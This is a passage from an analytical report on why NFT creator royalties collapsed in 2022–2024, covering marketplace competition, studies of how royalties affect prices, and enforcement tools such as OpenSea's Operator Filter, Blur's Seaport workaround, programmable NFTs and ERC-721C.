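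Newcomers also make incumbents less willing to keep enforcing royalties. Suppose an outsider enters with probability μ in each period and wipes out that period's profit. Two equal incumbents then need δ ≥ 1/(2 − μ) to keep cooperating. This threshold rises from 0.5 when entry is impossible to 0.67 when μ is one half, and approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. Incumbents have less to lose from a price war if their profits are likely to disappear anyway. Yin gave much the same reason for Magic Eden's decision, saying that without technical enforcement the market would have moved toward optional royalties regardless. Entry was easy because a standard token contract let a token's owner approve any marketplace, including a new one.

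The order of events fits this account. X2Y2, sudoswap, Yawww, Hadeswap and Solanart were all small when they stopped requiring royalties. Magic Eden and OpenSea, which had most of the trade on their blockchains, resisted at first but later gave in. LooksRare is a partial exception. It opened in January 2022 with no market share to lose, but it collected royalties until late October and competed by handing out tokens. Nothing in the market stopped newcomers from dropping royalties, but they could still choose to compete in other ways.

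### Blur, the slump and better tools

Blur cannot have been the only cause of the collapse, though many accounts blame it. Royalty-free sites had been taking trade from Magic Eden since August 2022, and Blur did not open to the public until October. After Magic Eden's decision that month, the four largest marketplaces on Solana had 99% of NFT sales there, and The Block reported that none of them required royalties. On Ethereum, Decentralised.co's figures show that the effective royalty rate on Bored Apes slipped in August and fell faster after Blur opened.

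Blur had other attractions. Its users earned "boxes" that would later turn into an unknown number of tokens, which gave them a reason to keep trading. Decentralised.co reports that Blur's share of volume fell from 83% on 19 February 2023 to 26% the next day, just after its first token giveaway ended. Blur also gave professional traders better tools than OpenSea did, with price histories, rarity data and the number of bids at each price.

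These advantages help explain Blur's lead over OpenSea. OpenSea matched Blur's charges in February 2023, but Blur still had over 70% of daily volume on Ethereum that August, according to Fortune (2023). Magic Eden, by contrast, began to regain market share soon after it matched its rivals' prices. Price may have been the main difference between marketplaces on Solana, while tokens and tools also mattered on Ethereum.

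Token rewards are a poor explanation for the end of royalties, though. If Blur had attracted the same traders and collected royalties in full, OpenSea would have lost its lead, but creators would still have been paid. LooksRare had already used tokens to attract enormous trading volume while charging royalties, although most of that trade was fake. The tokens probably sped up the collapse once royalties were optional, because people who traded constantly to earn rewards saved the most by not paying royalties.

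The fall in the NFT market better explains the timing. Betty blames the slowdown and the fight for market share that came with it. Creators received $1.5 billion in royalties between August 2021 and May 2022, according to Nansen figures in Fortune, and their income was falling before Blur arrived. A trader can pay an 8.1% charge and still make money when prices are rising quickly, but in a falling market the charge adds to the loss.

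A shrinking market also weakens cooperation between firms. In the repeated game, if demand changes by a fraction g each period, δ(1 + g) replaces δ. Forkast's sales figures for January and August 2022 imply a fall of about 24% a month. If marketplaces had expected that decline to continue, the maximum number of equal firms able to keep cooperating would have fallen from 66 to about four. They probably expected some recovery, so the real effect would have been smaller. The slump could not have ended royalties unless traders also had a cheaper marketplace to move to, since OpenSea and Magic Eden kept collecting royalties through the worst of it.

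### Whether buyers had already deducted the royalty

Some people in the business argued that royalties had never benefited creators, because buyers offered less to make up for them. Suppose someone expects to resell an NFT for 10 ETH. With no royalty, he will pay the creator up to 10 ETH. With a 10% royalty, he will pay at most 9 ETH, and the creator will receive the other 1 ETH from the resale, so the creator gets 10 ETH in total either way.

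In *Economics of NFTs*, Hemenway Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang (2022) examine this argument with a simple model. A creator sets a fixed initial price and a royalty r. A speculator decides whether to buy, and can later resell to an end-buyer for V, the most that buyer will pay. V averages μ. If the creator and the speculator have the same information and neither minds risk, the speculator will pay μ(1 − r) at the start. The creator expects another μr from the resale, so her expected total is μ whatever royalty she sets, and the objection is correct in this case.

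It stops being correct when the model becomes more realistic. Hemenway Falk and colleagues consider three changes:

- **Risk.** If the speculator dislikes risk, he will pay less for an NFT whose resale value is uncertain. A royalty makes the creator share that risk, so he will pay closer to the average. The best royalty is ηₛ/(ηₛ + η꜀), where ηₛ and η꜀ measure how much the speculator and the creator dislike risk. In one of their examples, the two would not trade at all without a royalty.
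- **Better-informed speculators.** Suppose V is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the speculator finds out which before he buys. A creator who charges 1 always sells and earns 1. If she charges 3, she sells half the time and earns 1.5 on average. Neither gets her the full average value of 2. A royalty gives her part of the resale price when the NFT turns out to be worth 3. The authors call this dynamic pricing, because her income rises with the value even though her initial price stays fixed.
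- **Collections.** A creator usually sells all the items in a collection at one price, whereas speculators can charge each end-buyer a different amount. A royalty gives her a share of what the keenest buyers pay, which economists call price discrimination.

If V follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and very high ones rare, royalties raise the creator's income by 172% when speculators are better informed and by 27% when she sells a collection of two items.

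But the creator earns those amounts by giving the NFTs away and charging a 100% royalty. The speculator then makes no profit, yet the model assumes he buys anyway. The free collections the paper cites have far lower royalties, such as 5% for Loot and 6.9% for Art Gobblers. At 5%, the model's benefits are much smaller. In the example where V is 1 or 3, a royalty adds nothing until it exceeds one third. With the exponential distribution, a 5% royalty raises the income from a single NFT by about 10%. When the creator and speculator dislike risk equally, a 5% royalty gives about a fifth of the gain from the ideal rate of 50%.

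Creators can also keep some of the NFTs, which lets them share in later price rises without a royalty. Larva Labs gave away 9,000 CryptoPunks and kept 1,000 to sell later. As Hemenway Falk and colleagues point out, this delays the creator's income, which is hard on anyone who needs the money now.

The argument that buyers deduct the royalty is also weaker for NFTs that creators had already sold. If buyers in 2021 paid less because they expected to owe a royalty on resale, they kept that discount when marketplaces made royalties optional, even though they could now skip the royalty. Creators could charge more for new collections to make up for the lost royalties, but they could not raise the price of NFTs they had sold in 2021.

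### What happened to prices and sales

The best evidence on actual prices comes from Tunç, Cavusoglu and Zheng (2024), in *Resale Royalty in Non-Fungible Token Marketplaces*. They studied almost 4.8 million NFTs from May 2020 to May 2023, using data from Rarible, a marketplace where creators could choose any royalty rate and the average rate was 10.2%. They compared NFTs by the same creator that carried different royalties, and adjusted for the days the creator made and sold each one.

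The study also uses a change in Rarible's rules. From October 2021, creators could put an NFT up for sale without first paying the network fee to record it on the blockchain. The 2,446 creators who switched to the new method then set lower royalties than the 953 who kept paying up front. This suggests creators had been using royalties partly to recover their costs. This comparison does not directly show how royalties affect prices, which the study estimates separately.

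NFTs with higher royalties fetched lower prices when creators first sold them. The study measures both price and royalty in logarithms, so its coefficient of −0.035 means that a 1% increase in the royalty goes with a price 0.035% lower. Doubling the royalty from 5% to 10% would lower the price by about 2.4%. The text of the study gives the drop for a 1% increase as 3% to 3.5%, which is too large by a factor of 100.

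Creators may set higher royalties on particular works for reasons that also affect the price. To deal with this, Tunç and colleagues ran a second analysis that predicts each royalty from the rates the same creator had set before. It implies that the price in ether falls by about 5.7% for the same doubling. If every buyer expected to resell once and fully deducted the royalty, the fall would be 5.3%. The two estimates are therefore consistent with buyers deducting between half and all of the royalty. In dollars, the second method gives a fall of about 14%, which is hard to explain by deduction alone and is a reason to treat its results with caution.

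Creators did not make up the difference later. Over the four years after the first sale, their total income from the sale and royalties was still about 2.3% lower when the royalty was twice as high, almost the same gap as after one month. Few of these NFTs can have earned much from resales. The lower prices came mainly from creators with above-median followers or past sales, and the authors suggest that these creators were too confident of future royalties.

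NFTs with higher royalties were also less likely to sell. Only 0.5% of listings on Rarible led to a sale, and the odds were about a fifth lower when the royalty was twice as high. NFTs with higher royalties that did sell took somewhat longer to do so. If royalties discourage sales in general, marketplaces lose commission by collecting them, and x in the table above could be higher than 50. In that case, even a marketplace with no competitors would have had a reason to make royalties optional.

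Tunç and colleagues think that buyers dislike sharing ownership with the creator, because royalties lowered prices even for buyers who never listed the NFT for resale. This is fairly weak evidence, since someone may buy an NFT to resell it but never list it because its price has fallen. The estimated difference between buyers who relisted and those who did not was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of resale plans.

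Rarible's market was very different from the one that produced most royalties. Yuga Labs earned far more from Bored Ape royalties than from the first sale, and a study of NFTs that mostly never sold cannot show that Yuga would have done better without royalties. It does suggest that a typical artist gained little from a high royalty, which fits the fact that royalty income was concentrated in a few hundred collections. The study does not show whether the prospect of royalties led people to make more or better NFTs, which was one of the main arguments for royalties.

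Royalties may also have made prices more trustworthy by discouraging wash trading. The product manager in the *NFTDisk* case study said this would make her more likely to buy NFTs with royalties.

### The ownership argument

Some collectors objected to mandatory royalties regardless of their economic effects, because they had bought their NFTs and wanted to decide for themselves how to sell them. The nft now article *Magic Eden Makes Creator Royalties Optional. We Got Community Feedback* sets this objection against the harm to smaller artists. At Magic Eden's town hall, ChartFu said that "if you want to enforce royalties, you have to give up full ownership". Betty answers that creators should decide how people distribute their work, and that collectors who dislike the terms are free not to buy.

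That is a reasonable answer to a buyer who knew the terms. Many buyers didn't know them, because OpenSea at first showed no royalty at checkout and let creators raise it later. The ownership argument has little force against a marketplace that deducts a royalty from its sales, because the owner can sell somewhere else. It is much stronger against a token that blocks transfers through certain marketplaces, because the owner can't use them even if she and a buyer both want to.

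## Attempts to exclude marketplaces that did not pay

In September 2022, two groups tried to make it harder to trade NFTs without paying royalties. Magic Eden gave creators a tool to blur the pictures of NFTs traded without a royalty. About two weeks later, the makers of the art project QQL wrote a ban on the marketplace X2Y2 into their token. OpenSea offered a similar ban to all new Ethereum collections that November, and Yuga Labs later tried an ordinary legal contract with a marketplace.

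### Warning labels

Magic Eden launched its blurring tool, MetaShield, on 12 September with Coral Cube, another marketplace. nft now's *Magic Eden Opens Up About Its Controversial NFT Tool* explains that creators could find sales from their collections made without the full royalty, then blur or watermark the NFT's picture. They could undo the change later. MetaShield also calculated the unpaid royalty as a debt, which anyone could settle, not just the NFT's owner.

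Only the creator could apply MetaShield, so creators had to find the unpaid sales themselves and take the blame for each blurred picture. A Magic Eden spokesperson said it was "not our role to define or augment ownership of people's NFTs". The penalty fell on the NFT's current owner, after the seller had been able to keep the money and the marketplace had collected its fee. The publication nft now compared this to holding an NFT for ransom.

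Creators relied on owners' enthusiasm to keep a collection valuable, so they had good reason not to deface owners' pictures over a fee of a few percent. That probably explains why, by Magic Eden's own account, nobody used the tool. The company made royalties optional 33 days after launching the tool.

The documentation for TON, a blockchain with close links to the messaging app Telegram, describes a much harsher label. Under its NFT 2.0 specification, a sale that breaks the royalty rules changes a field called royalty_violation to "true" in the file that describes the NFT. A blurred version then replaces the picture, and three kinds of software have to respond:

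- Wallets block the owner from transferring, selling or destroying the NFT.
- Explorers, the sites where people look up blockchain records, show a warning.
- Marketplaces remove the NFT from search results and disable trading in it.

If a marketplace ignores a collection's royalty rules, every NFT from the collection traded there gets the same label. A buyer who saves a few percent by buying there ends up with an NFT that is hard to sell or even transfer. Gifts and transfers between a person's own wallets remain free of royalties.

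This is a more serious threat than a blurred picture, but it depends on many companies cooperating. The NFT's own contract does not change, so a wallet that ignores the label can still send the NFT. Wallet makers lose less than marketplaces by enforcing royalties because they don't compete on the cost of a trade, but they have to stop customers from moving NFTs they own.

The mandatory charges also do not go mainly to creators. On each resale, 2.5% goes to a TON community fund, whose uses include supporting creators, and 2.5% goes to a fund for future Telegram projects. Any royalty the collection sets is added to these charges.

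The specification appears aimed mainly at collectible Telegram stickers. A guide by REP (2025) says that stickers were not yet on the blockchain that August, and that people traded them on outside marketplaces. Users can now turn them into NFTs and trade them on Getgems, TON's largest NFT marketplace, according to MEXC's *Telegram Embraces Web3 with NFT Stickers*. TON's documentation gives no figures for labeled NFTs or royalties collected, so it is unclear whether the threat works.

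### QQL's ban on X2Y2

On Ethereum, each NFT collection has its own token contract, so a creator can write rules into it before the first sale. Most Solana creators could not do this in 2022. More than 99% of Solana's NFTs ran on one shared program, which did not enforce royalties, according to The Defiant.

In late September 2022, Tyler Hobbs, the artist behind Fidenza, and the software engineer Dandelion Wist excluded the marketplace X2Y2 from trading in their QQL Mint Pass. The pass let its owner create an official artwork with QQL's algorithm, and it brought in $17 million on its first day. Its contract blocked any transfer that X2Y2 tried to make, but owners could still sell the pass on other marketplaces.

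X2Y2 replied a day later, according to The Block's *NFT platform X2Y2 hits back at blacklist by Tyler Hobbs' QQL*. It argued that people whose NFTs can only go where someone else permits are "not the real owners anymore", and compared QQL to the music industry. X2Y2 complained that QQL had never set a royalty on its platform, and said more than 98% of X2Y2 users had chosen to pay royalties that month.

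The last claim is hard to reconcile with the Proof research director's figure of about 75% for late September, although X2Y2 may have counted anyone who paid part of the royalty. In any case, few buyers were still paying a month later, so QQL's creators were right to worry.

Farokh, an NFT influencer, answered the ownership argument by asking why an artist could not choose where to sell if a marketplace could choose what the artist earned. This reply supports the creator's right to set terms, but it does not justify limiting what an owner can do.

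A ban by one collection deprived X2Y2 only of its trade in that collection. It also didn't block marketplaces that QQL's creators had not thought to name. OpenSea's version addressed both problems by letting many collections share one list of blocked marketplaces, which OpenSea kept up to date.

### How the Operator Filter worked

OpenSea's blocklist, the Operator Filter, became available on 8 November 2022. Its documentation, OpenSea's *Operator Filter Registry*, sets out the process:

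1. The creator adds OpenSea's code to a new token contract. By default, the contract then follows OpenSea's list of banned marketplace contracts, which sits in a separate contract called the registry. OpenSea can change the list without anyone touching the token.
2. An owner who wants to sell on a marketplace has to approve its contract as an operator. The token contract checks the registry and refuses the approval if the marketplace is on the list.
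3. The token contract checks again whenever an operator tries to transfer an NFT. Owners can still send NFTs directly to anyone they like.
4. When the creator issues the first NFT, OpenSea tests whether banned marketplaces can transfer it. If they can, OpenSea does not enforce the collection's royalties. It also stops enforcing them if it later detects sales through a banned marketplace.

The registry can ban code as well as addresses, so a marketplace could not escape a ban by putting an identical copy of its contract at a new address. A marketplace went on the list if its main site let traders skip a royalty that OpenSea would have charged on a similar sale. Helping people avoid royalties by wrapping NFTs was also grounds for a ban. One published version of the list has nine contracts, belonging to LooksRare, sudoswap and NFTX. Blur is missing, presumably because that version dates from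 after February 2023, when OpenSea stopped banning marketplaces whose policy matched its own.

OpenSea admitted that the filter was "not a foolproof approach". The aim was to make it harder to avoid royalties on a large scale.

The filter put pressure on creators as well as marketplaces. A creator who wanted her NFTs to trade on Blur or LooksRare had to give up enforced royalties on OpenSea, where most trading still happened. The pseudonymous data analyst Panda Jackson (2023) reported in *Blur cleverly bypasses OpenSea's blacklist control* that 92% of OpenSea's transactions had enforced royalties, compared with 19% elsewhere. Most creators who faced the choice therefore chose OpenSea.

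The filter seemed to work at first. CoinDesk reported that X2Y2 had gone back to mandatory royalties by the start of December. The Defiant, however, attributes such reversals to pressure from angry artists. In January 2023, Yuga Labs released the Sewer Pass, an NFT that gave access to a game called *Dookey Dash*. Its contract blocked Blur, sudoswap, LooksRare and NFTX, according to The Block's *Yuga Labs blacklists Blur, SudoSwap and other marketplaces in Sewer Pass mint*. Sales of Sewer Passes reached 6,510 ETH, or $9.9 million, within about a day of the launch, Blockworks reported.

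But most NFTs were out of the filter's reach, because their contracts dated from before November 2022 and nobody could alter them. The illustrative game between two marketplaces shows why this mattered. A marketplace that made royalties optional while its rival collected them earned 80 instead of 50. If it also lost access to a share φ of all trade, it would earn

80(1 − φ)

which is still more than 50 unless φ is above 37.5%. New collections with the filter can hardly have made up that much of the market in its first few months. The share would have grown as new collections replaced old ones, so Blur had reason to find a way around the ban early.

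### Blur's route through Seaport

Blur first asked OpenSea to take it off the list. Blur had promised to enforce royalties on new collections, and its chief executive, known as Pacman, argued that this met OpenSea's conditions. According to Jackson, OpenSea refused because its policy required a marketplace to enforce royalties on all collections.

In late January 2023, Blur opened a second trading system built on Seaport, a marketplace contract that OpenSea had released free for anyone to use. More than 20 teams were already building on Seaport. Blur's website automatically used the new system to trade NFTs that blocked Blur, and its old contract to trade all others.

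The filter could not block Blur's sales without also blocking OpenSea's, because both now reached the token through Seaport. A token contract can identify the contract trying to move an NFT, but not the website the buyer used. CoinDesk's *Blur Reportedly Finds Loophole in OpenSea's Blocklist as Marketplace War Escalates* (2023) reported the loophole on 31 January, less than three months after the filter's launch.

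The workaround didn't harm creators at first, because Blur charged the full royalty on trades that went through Seaport, according to The Defiant's *Blur Adopts Seaport To Sidestep OpenSea Filter*. Jackson advised creators to block Blur, since doing so now got them full royalties on both sites. The workaround hurt OpenSea, which no longer had the new collections to itself. Blur took 10% of the trade in them within days, without announcing the change.

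Decentralised.co puts OpenSea's loss on the Sewer Pass at about $220,000, or 40%, over more than 4,000 trades on Blur. This refers to OpenSea's own marketplace fee, not creator royalties. At a 2.5% fee, $220,000 corresponds to sales of $8.8 million, or about $2,200 a trade, which is close to the price of the cheapest Sewer Passes just after launch (1.4 ETH, or roughly $2,100). The 40% is then presumably Blur's share of Sewer Pass trading.

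Creators could collect full royalties on both sites for only about two weeks. On 15 February, Pacman wrote that the two marketplaces' policies now made this impossible, and urged creators to block OpenSea. The Block's *Blur CEO urges creators to 'block OpenSea'* (2023) reports that Blur promised full royalties to collections that did so, and made their creators eligible for its next round of rewards. OpenSea had earlier used the same method against Blur.

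Galaxy's analysts thought Blur wanted to force OpenSea to cooperate, according to Blockworks' *Keep Your Eye on the Blur v. OpenSea Fight*. If so, Blur succeeded within two days, as OpenSea made royalties optional and stopped blocking marketplaces that did the same.

### Whether the filter protected creators or OpenSea

Some artists had suspected from the start that OpenSea was protecting its market share. Artnet News' *OpenSea’s New Tool Enforces Royalties for NFT Creators* quotes Bobby Hundreds, creator of the Adam Bomb Squad collection. He thought the tool was "arguably pretty cool for creators", but noted that it limited new collections to OpenSea and other marketplaces that paid royalties, and that people were already calling it anti-competitive. The generative artist Dmitri Cherniak called the tool "absolutely bonkers from a decentralization standpoint".

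Good evidence supports the suspicion. OpenSea had collected royalties on its own sales for years without a blocklist, but it refused to do so for new collections unless they banned its competitors. It also turned down Blur's offer to enforce royalties only on new collections, then adopted a very similar policy itself in February.

OpenSea could reasonably answer that it was collecting royalties on all collections when it refused Blur's offer, and was asking Blur to do the same. Enforcing royalties only on its own site would also have done little for creators if their NFTs could trade more cheaply elsewhere. A ban on marketplaces that didn't pay helped both creators and OpenSea, so the ban is weak evidence of which OpenSea cared about more. Better evidence is that OpenSea weakened its royalty policy once the ban stopped protecting its market share, less than three weeks after the workaround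 became public.

OpenSea switched the filter off on 31 August 2023, just under ten months after launching it. It gave three reasons in its announcement: other marketplaces had not cooperated, owners expected full control of their NFTs and, "perhaps most importantly", creators had other ways to earn money. OpenSea admitted that it could not block a marketplace that used Seaport without also blocking those that paid royalties, and described the filter as only as effective as "its weakest link". It added that some creators had also complained about the limits on where their collections could trade.

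OpenSea also accused Blur, LooksRare and a marketplace called Dew of getting around the filter "to avoid enforcing creator fees". The accusation is misleading about Blur, which charged full royalties on the trades it sent through Seaport in January. Blur did avoid royalties on older collections, but those had never used the filter.

After OpenSea gave up on the registry, creators could still use it by following someone else's list. NiftyKit's *Updating Operator Filter (Blocking Blur and OpenSea)* explains how to switch a collection to a Magic Eden list that blocked both OpenSea and Blur.

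### The contract between Yuga Labs and Magic Eden

Anne Rose, a lawyer at the British firm Mishcon de Reya, told Fortune (2023) that smart contracts are "neither smart nor contracts" and that creators still had to rely on platforms to enforce royalties. Yuga Labs tried to make relying on a platform safer by using a legal contract. On 27 February 2024, Magic Eden opened an Ethereum marketplace, developed with Yuga, that was contractually required to honor royalties.

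Magic Eden (2024) also announced a Creator's Alliance with dozens of members, including the companies behind Azuki and Pudgy Penguins, and promised that Magic Eden and Yuga would support only marketplaces that honored royalties. Traders earned reward points, and Magic Eden set aside 500 commemorative NFTs for the people whose trades produced the most royalties. This gave traders a reason to pay royalties, unlike earlier reward schemes, which had encouraged them to trade as cheaply as possible.

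The day before the launch, Yuga said it would block marketplaces that did not pay every creator. In *Exclusive Interview* (Lorepunk, 2024), a Yuga product manager known as PPMan said that paying Yuga alone would not be enough. For example, Yuga would block the original version of sudoswap but allow the second version, which pays royalties to everyone.

The block did not cover the Bored Apes or the related Mutant Apes, which brought in the vast majority of Yuga's royalties, because Yuga could only block marketplaces for collections that already had a filter in their contracts. Steven Zheng, an analyst quoted in The Block's *Yuga Labs protects NFT royalties ahead of Magic Eden's Ethereum marketplace launch*, said the decision "doesn't move the needle much" for Yuga's royalty income. Owners of the most valuable Yuga NFTs could still sell them on OpenSea or Blur.

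Magic Eden enforced royalties on all NFTs listed directly on its site, but it also displayed listings from other marketplaces and could not control the royalties on those. A customer who wanted the lowest price could therefore use Magic Eden to buy from a seller who paid the creator nothing.

The marketplace enforced royalties for less than seven months. From 20 September 2024, sellers who listed an Ethereum NFT could choose to pay the full royalty, half of it or none, according to Magic Eden's *Optional Royalties on Ethereum*. This choice did not apply to collections built on ERC-721C, a token design that can restrict transfers to approved marketplaces. Magic Eden's earlier policy had also let creators enforce royalties with the Operator Filter, but the new policy did not. Nifty Notes' *Have Magic Eden dealt a major blow to NFT creators?* reports that some people praised the change for giving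 collectors more power, while others worried about creators.

Yuga responded by ending Magic Eden's exclusive rights to two collections from its online game world, the Kodas and the expanded Otherdeeds. It cited trading of 18 ETH (about $45,000) in the previous week. These details come from The Defiant's *Magic Eden Shifts to Optional Creator Royalties for EVM Chains*, an AI-generated article, so they are less certain than the policy change. If the figure is right, a 5% royalty would have earned Yuga less than 1 ETH that week.

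Magic Eden's launch announcement does not say how long the contract would last or what would happen if Magic Eden broke it, so it is unclear whether the change in September was a breach. Either way, Yuga had little to gain from holding Magic Eden to full royalties on so little trade. Magic Eden closed the marketplace in March 2026, according to Art Blocks' *Royalty enforcement (ERC-721C / ERC-1155C)* (2026).

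### Who had to cooperate

The contract failed because it bound only Magic Eden. The legal duty made it harder for the company to change its policy, but OpenSea and Blur could still offer cheaper trades in most of the same NFTs, so traders had no reason to stay. Magic Eden had been in much the same position on Solana in 2022, when it tried to keep royalties mandatory while smaller sites took its customers.

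The Operator Filter was meant to block competitors that did not pay royalties, but it worked only as long as they accepted the ban. Blur had the most to gain from getting around the ban, and it could do so with OpenSea's own free software. MetaShield could work without the cooperation of rival marketplaces, but only if creators punished the people who owned their work.

A blocklist also favors new marketplaces, because it permits any marketplace not yet on it. OpenSea had to find each new marketplace, examine its policy and add its contract to the list, and the marketplace could trade in the meantime. An allowlist instead requires a new marketplace to get approval before its first sale.

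## Royalties enforced by the token or by law

In 2023, new token designs let creators enforce royalties through an allowlist, first on Solana and then on Ethereum. European Union law requires a royalty on professional resales of paintings and sculptures, and researchers have studied its effects more closely than those of the NFT designs.

### Programmable NFTs on Solana

Nearly all Solana NFTs ran on Metaplex's software. Its Token Metadata program stored each NFT's royalty rate, but a more basic Solana program, SPL Token, recorded who held the NFT. Anyone could move an NFT by calling SPL Token directly, bypassing the program that stored the royalty rate.

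Metaplex closed the gap in February 2023. As Metaplex's *Programmable NFTs (pNFTs)* explains, the account that holds a programmable NFT stays frozen, so SPL Token rejects any direct attempt to move the NFT. To settle a sale, a marketplace must call Token Metadata, which checks the request against rules chosen by the creator. A typical rule permits the transfer only if the marketplace's program is on a list. If the request passes, Token Metadata unfreezes the account, moves the NFT and refreezes the account in a single instruction, so no one else can move the NFT while the account is unfrozen.

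Many collections can share one set of rules, so a marketplace that stops paying royalties loses access to all of those collections at once. Metaplex calls this "a strong incentive" to keep paying. In the earlier example of two marketplaces, dropping royalties stopped being profitable once a marketplace lost more than 37.5% of all trade by doing so. A shared set of rules could plausibly cover that much trade on Solana, where almost every NFT used the same software.

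Creators could also use the shared software to apply the rules to older collections. According to The Defiant, they could do this after a community vote, or without one if they gave 14 days' notice. Under the second option, owners who had bought an unrestricted NFT could have it restricted against their wishes.

### ERC-721C and OpenSea's return to enforcement

On Ethereum, the gaming company Limit Break introduced a token design called ERC-721C. Its chief executive, Gabriel Leydon, said creators could "block exchanges for real now, and there's nothing they can do about it", as quoted in nft now's *What Is ERC721-C, and Could It Solve Web3's Royalty Issues?*

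An ERC-721C token contract stores the address of a second contract, the transfer validator. On every transfer, the token contract sends the validator the addresses of the caller, the current owner and the new owner, along with the token's number. If the validator rejects the transfer, the whole transaction fails, including the payment.

Checking only the caller's address would have repeated the weakness of OpenSea's Operator Filter, which could not tell Blur from OpenSea when both used the Seaport contract. OpenSea's *Creator Fee Enforcement* describes a way to tell them apart:

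1. The seller's order names an OpenSea contract, the SignedZone, that has to authorize the sale.
2. The buyer's transaction includes a signature from OpenSea's server.
3. Just before the transfer, the SignedZone sets a temporary flag in the validator, which permits Seaport to move that NFT.
4. Seaport moves the NFT. The token contract calls the validator, which finds the flag and lets the transfer go ahead.
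5. The SignedZone removes the flag.

Another site can still use Seaport, but the flag will be missing unless OpenSea has signed the sale. So Blur's workaround of January 2023 would fail, but creators now depend on OpenSea to keep signing sales.

OpenSea announced support for ERC-721C in April 2024, about a month after making royalties optional for every collection. It said that an Ethereum upgrade on 13 March had made the new checks possible. According to OpenSea's *Creator earnings*, a collection's contract had to follow ERC-721C or be upgradeable to it, and the creator had to switch on enforcement in OpenSea's settings. Until the creator did this, nobody could buy the collection's NFTs on OpenSea. Collections made with OpenSea's own tools before 2 April 2024 were not eligible.

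Enforced NFTs could trade on OpenSea and on marketplaces that used Limit Break's Payment Processor, a trading contract that pays the royalty. Magic Eden was one of them. Creators could add other marketplaces by hand.

### Earnings matching

OpenSea attached a condition it calls "earnings matching". If a creator's contract lets people trade at a lower royalty elsewhere, OpenSea may reduce the creator's royalty on its own marketplace to the same level. In the example on OpenSea's help page, a creator who sets 5% on OpenSea and 3% on another marketplace may receive 3% on both.

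This is a matching clause, and its effect depends on who can trigger it. With an allowlist, only the creator can, because a marketplace with a lower royalty cannot trade the NFT until she approves it. With a blocklist, any new marketplace could trigger it by opening with a lower royalty, and the creator would lose income on OpenSea until she blocked that marketplace.

Matching also means that a creator can lose money by approving a marketplace with a lower royalty. Suppose a collection has 100 ETH of monthly trade on OpenSea at a 5% royalty, which pays the creator 5 ETH. If she approves a marketplace that charges 3%, OpenSea matches it, and she needs about 167 ETH of total monthly trade to earn the same amount. The new marketplace therefore has to bring in about 67 ETH of trade that would not otherwise have happened. The policy protects both the creator's full rate and OpenSea's market share,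 much as the Operator Filter did.

### Ways around an allowlist

Owners can still sell privately. Magic Eden's *How to check ERC721C Authorizers and Whitelists* lists ten security levels for Limit Break's validator, and the recommended one lets an owner send an NFT directly to anyone. Stricter levels block direct transfers, but then even a gift has to go through an approved contract.

A private sale requires trust, because one person has to pay or hand over the NFT first. Das and colleagues found few suspected cases in 2021, when sellers on OpenSea could not otherwise avoid the royalty. Private sales are most likely for expensive NFTs, where the royalty is large enough to justify some trouble and risk. A 5% royalty on an 80 ETH sale, for example, is 4 ETH.

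A second workaround, described by a16z crypto, is to build a site that sells an NFT for $0 on an approved marketplace that honors royalties, while the buyer pays the real price separately. A 5% royalty on that sale is $0. OpenSea has to sign each sale of an enforced NFT, so it could presumably refuse sales at suspicious prices, but it would have to distinguish royalty evasion from genuine bargains and gifts.

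Wrapping is the hardest to prevent, because the creator's rules do not cover the substitute token. According to a16z crypto, the only effective defense is to stop all smart contracts from owning the NFT. That would also shut out the many people who now use wallets that are themselves smart contracts. Limit Break's validator, whose code is published on the block explorer Monadscan, offers a partial defense with a separate setting for whether smart wallets may transfer NFTs directly. Blocking such transfers should make it hard for a wrapping contract to release an NFT, but it also inconveniences honest owners of smart wallets.

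### The price of control

An allowlist limits which applications an NFT works with. Lending services take custody of NFTs as collateral, rental services and some games need to move them, and groups may want to hold one jointly. Each of these uses can require the creator's approval. a16z crypto gives the example of a developer whose new marketplace pays royalties, but who would still have to persuade the creators of every collection to add it to their allowlists.

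The list also gives whoever runs it power over property that others have paid for. In *Proposal for a New ERC*, an online discussion about making Limit Break's design an official standard, one participant argued that ERC-721C turns sole ownership into joint ownership with whoever controls the validator. A supporter replied that creators can choose any validator. This addresses the concern about Limit Break's power, but creators would still have power over tokens they have sold.

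As with the Operator Filter, most older Ethereum collections cannot adopt the rules. Limit Break's code includes a version that lets owners lock up an old NFT and receive one with enforced royalties, but few owners have a reason to accept a royalty they can currently avoid. In 2022, OpenSea could offer creators of such collections only mild remedies. It advised them to give owners incentives to pay and to stop linking to marketplaces that avoided fees (The Daily Hodl, 2022).

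Concentrating trade in a few approved contracts also creates a security risk. In 2026, thieves exploited a flaw in an old Limit Break payment processor that Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. White reports in *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* that many owners had never withdrawn the permissions they once gave the processor. A researcher moved 23,155 NFTs to safety before the thieves could take them. The stolen NFTs included Meebits, which are older than ERC-721C, so the flaw was in the trading contract, not in enforced tokens. Any widely used marketplace contract could fail like this, but owners of enforced NFTs have fewer alternatives.

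### Two proposals that rely on incentives

a16z crypto suggests two ways to collect royalties with less control over where people trade. One would let a marketplace add itself to an allowlist by putting down a deposit. If it then failed to pay royalties, the creator could remove it and confiscate the money. New marketplaces would no longer have to wait for permission.

Somebody would have to decide whether a marketplace had cheated, which is hard to prove on a blockchain. If creators kept confiscated deposits, they would have a motive to accuse honest marketplaces, so it might be better to destroy the deposits. Each deposit would also have to exceed the profit a marketplace could make from extra trade before the creator caught it cheating, and that amount rises with a collection's popularity. Separate deposits for thousands of collections would be unaffordable, but a16z crypto says one large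 deposit might cover many.

The other proposal, the "right of reclaim", needs no list. The token contract would record two owners: the wallet that holds the NFT, and the last wallet to have paid the creator a fee. If they differ, the wallet that paid could take the NFT back at any time. Someone who buys an NFT without paying the fee would therefore risk the seller keeping the money and reclaiming the NFT. People who move NFTs between their own wallets would face no such risk, and someone who receives a gift can usually trust the giver.

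The fee would be a fixed amount, not a percentage of the sale price. A fee of 0.5 ETH is 5% of a 10 ETH sale but 50% if the price falls to 1 ETH, so creators would have to keep adjusting it in such an unstable market.

Huber and Schlosberg describe a similar design, ERC-7526, in which the fee does follow the price. The buyer declares what the NFT is worth and pays a percentage of that value as the fee. For a limited time, anyone can then buy the NFT at the declared value, and if someone does, the first buyer gets the fee back. A buyer who declares too little is likely to lose the NFT for less than it is worth.

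Suppose the royalty is 5% and the NFT sells for 10 ETH. If the buyer declares less than 9.5 ETH, the seller can profit by buying the NFT back, paying the 0.5 ETH royalty on its full value and selling it again for 10 ETH. The buyer can therefore save at most 5% of 0.5 ETH, or 0.025 ETH.

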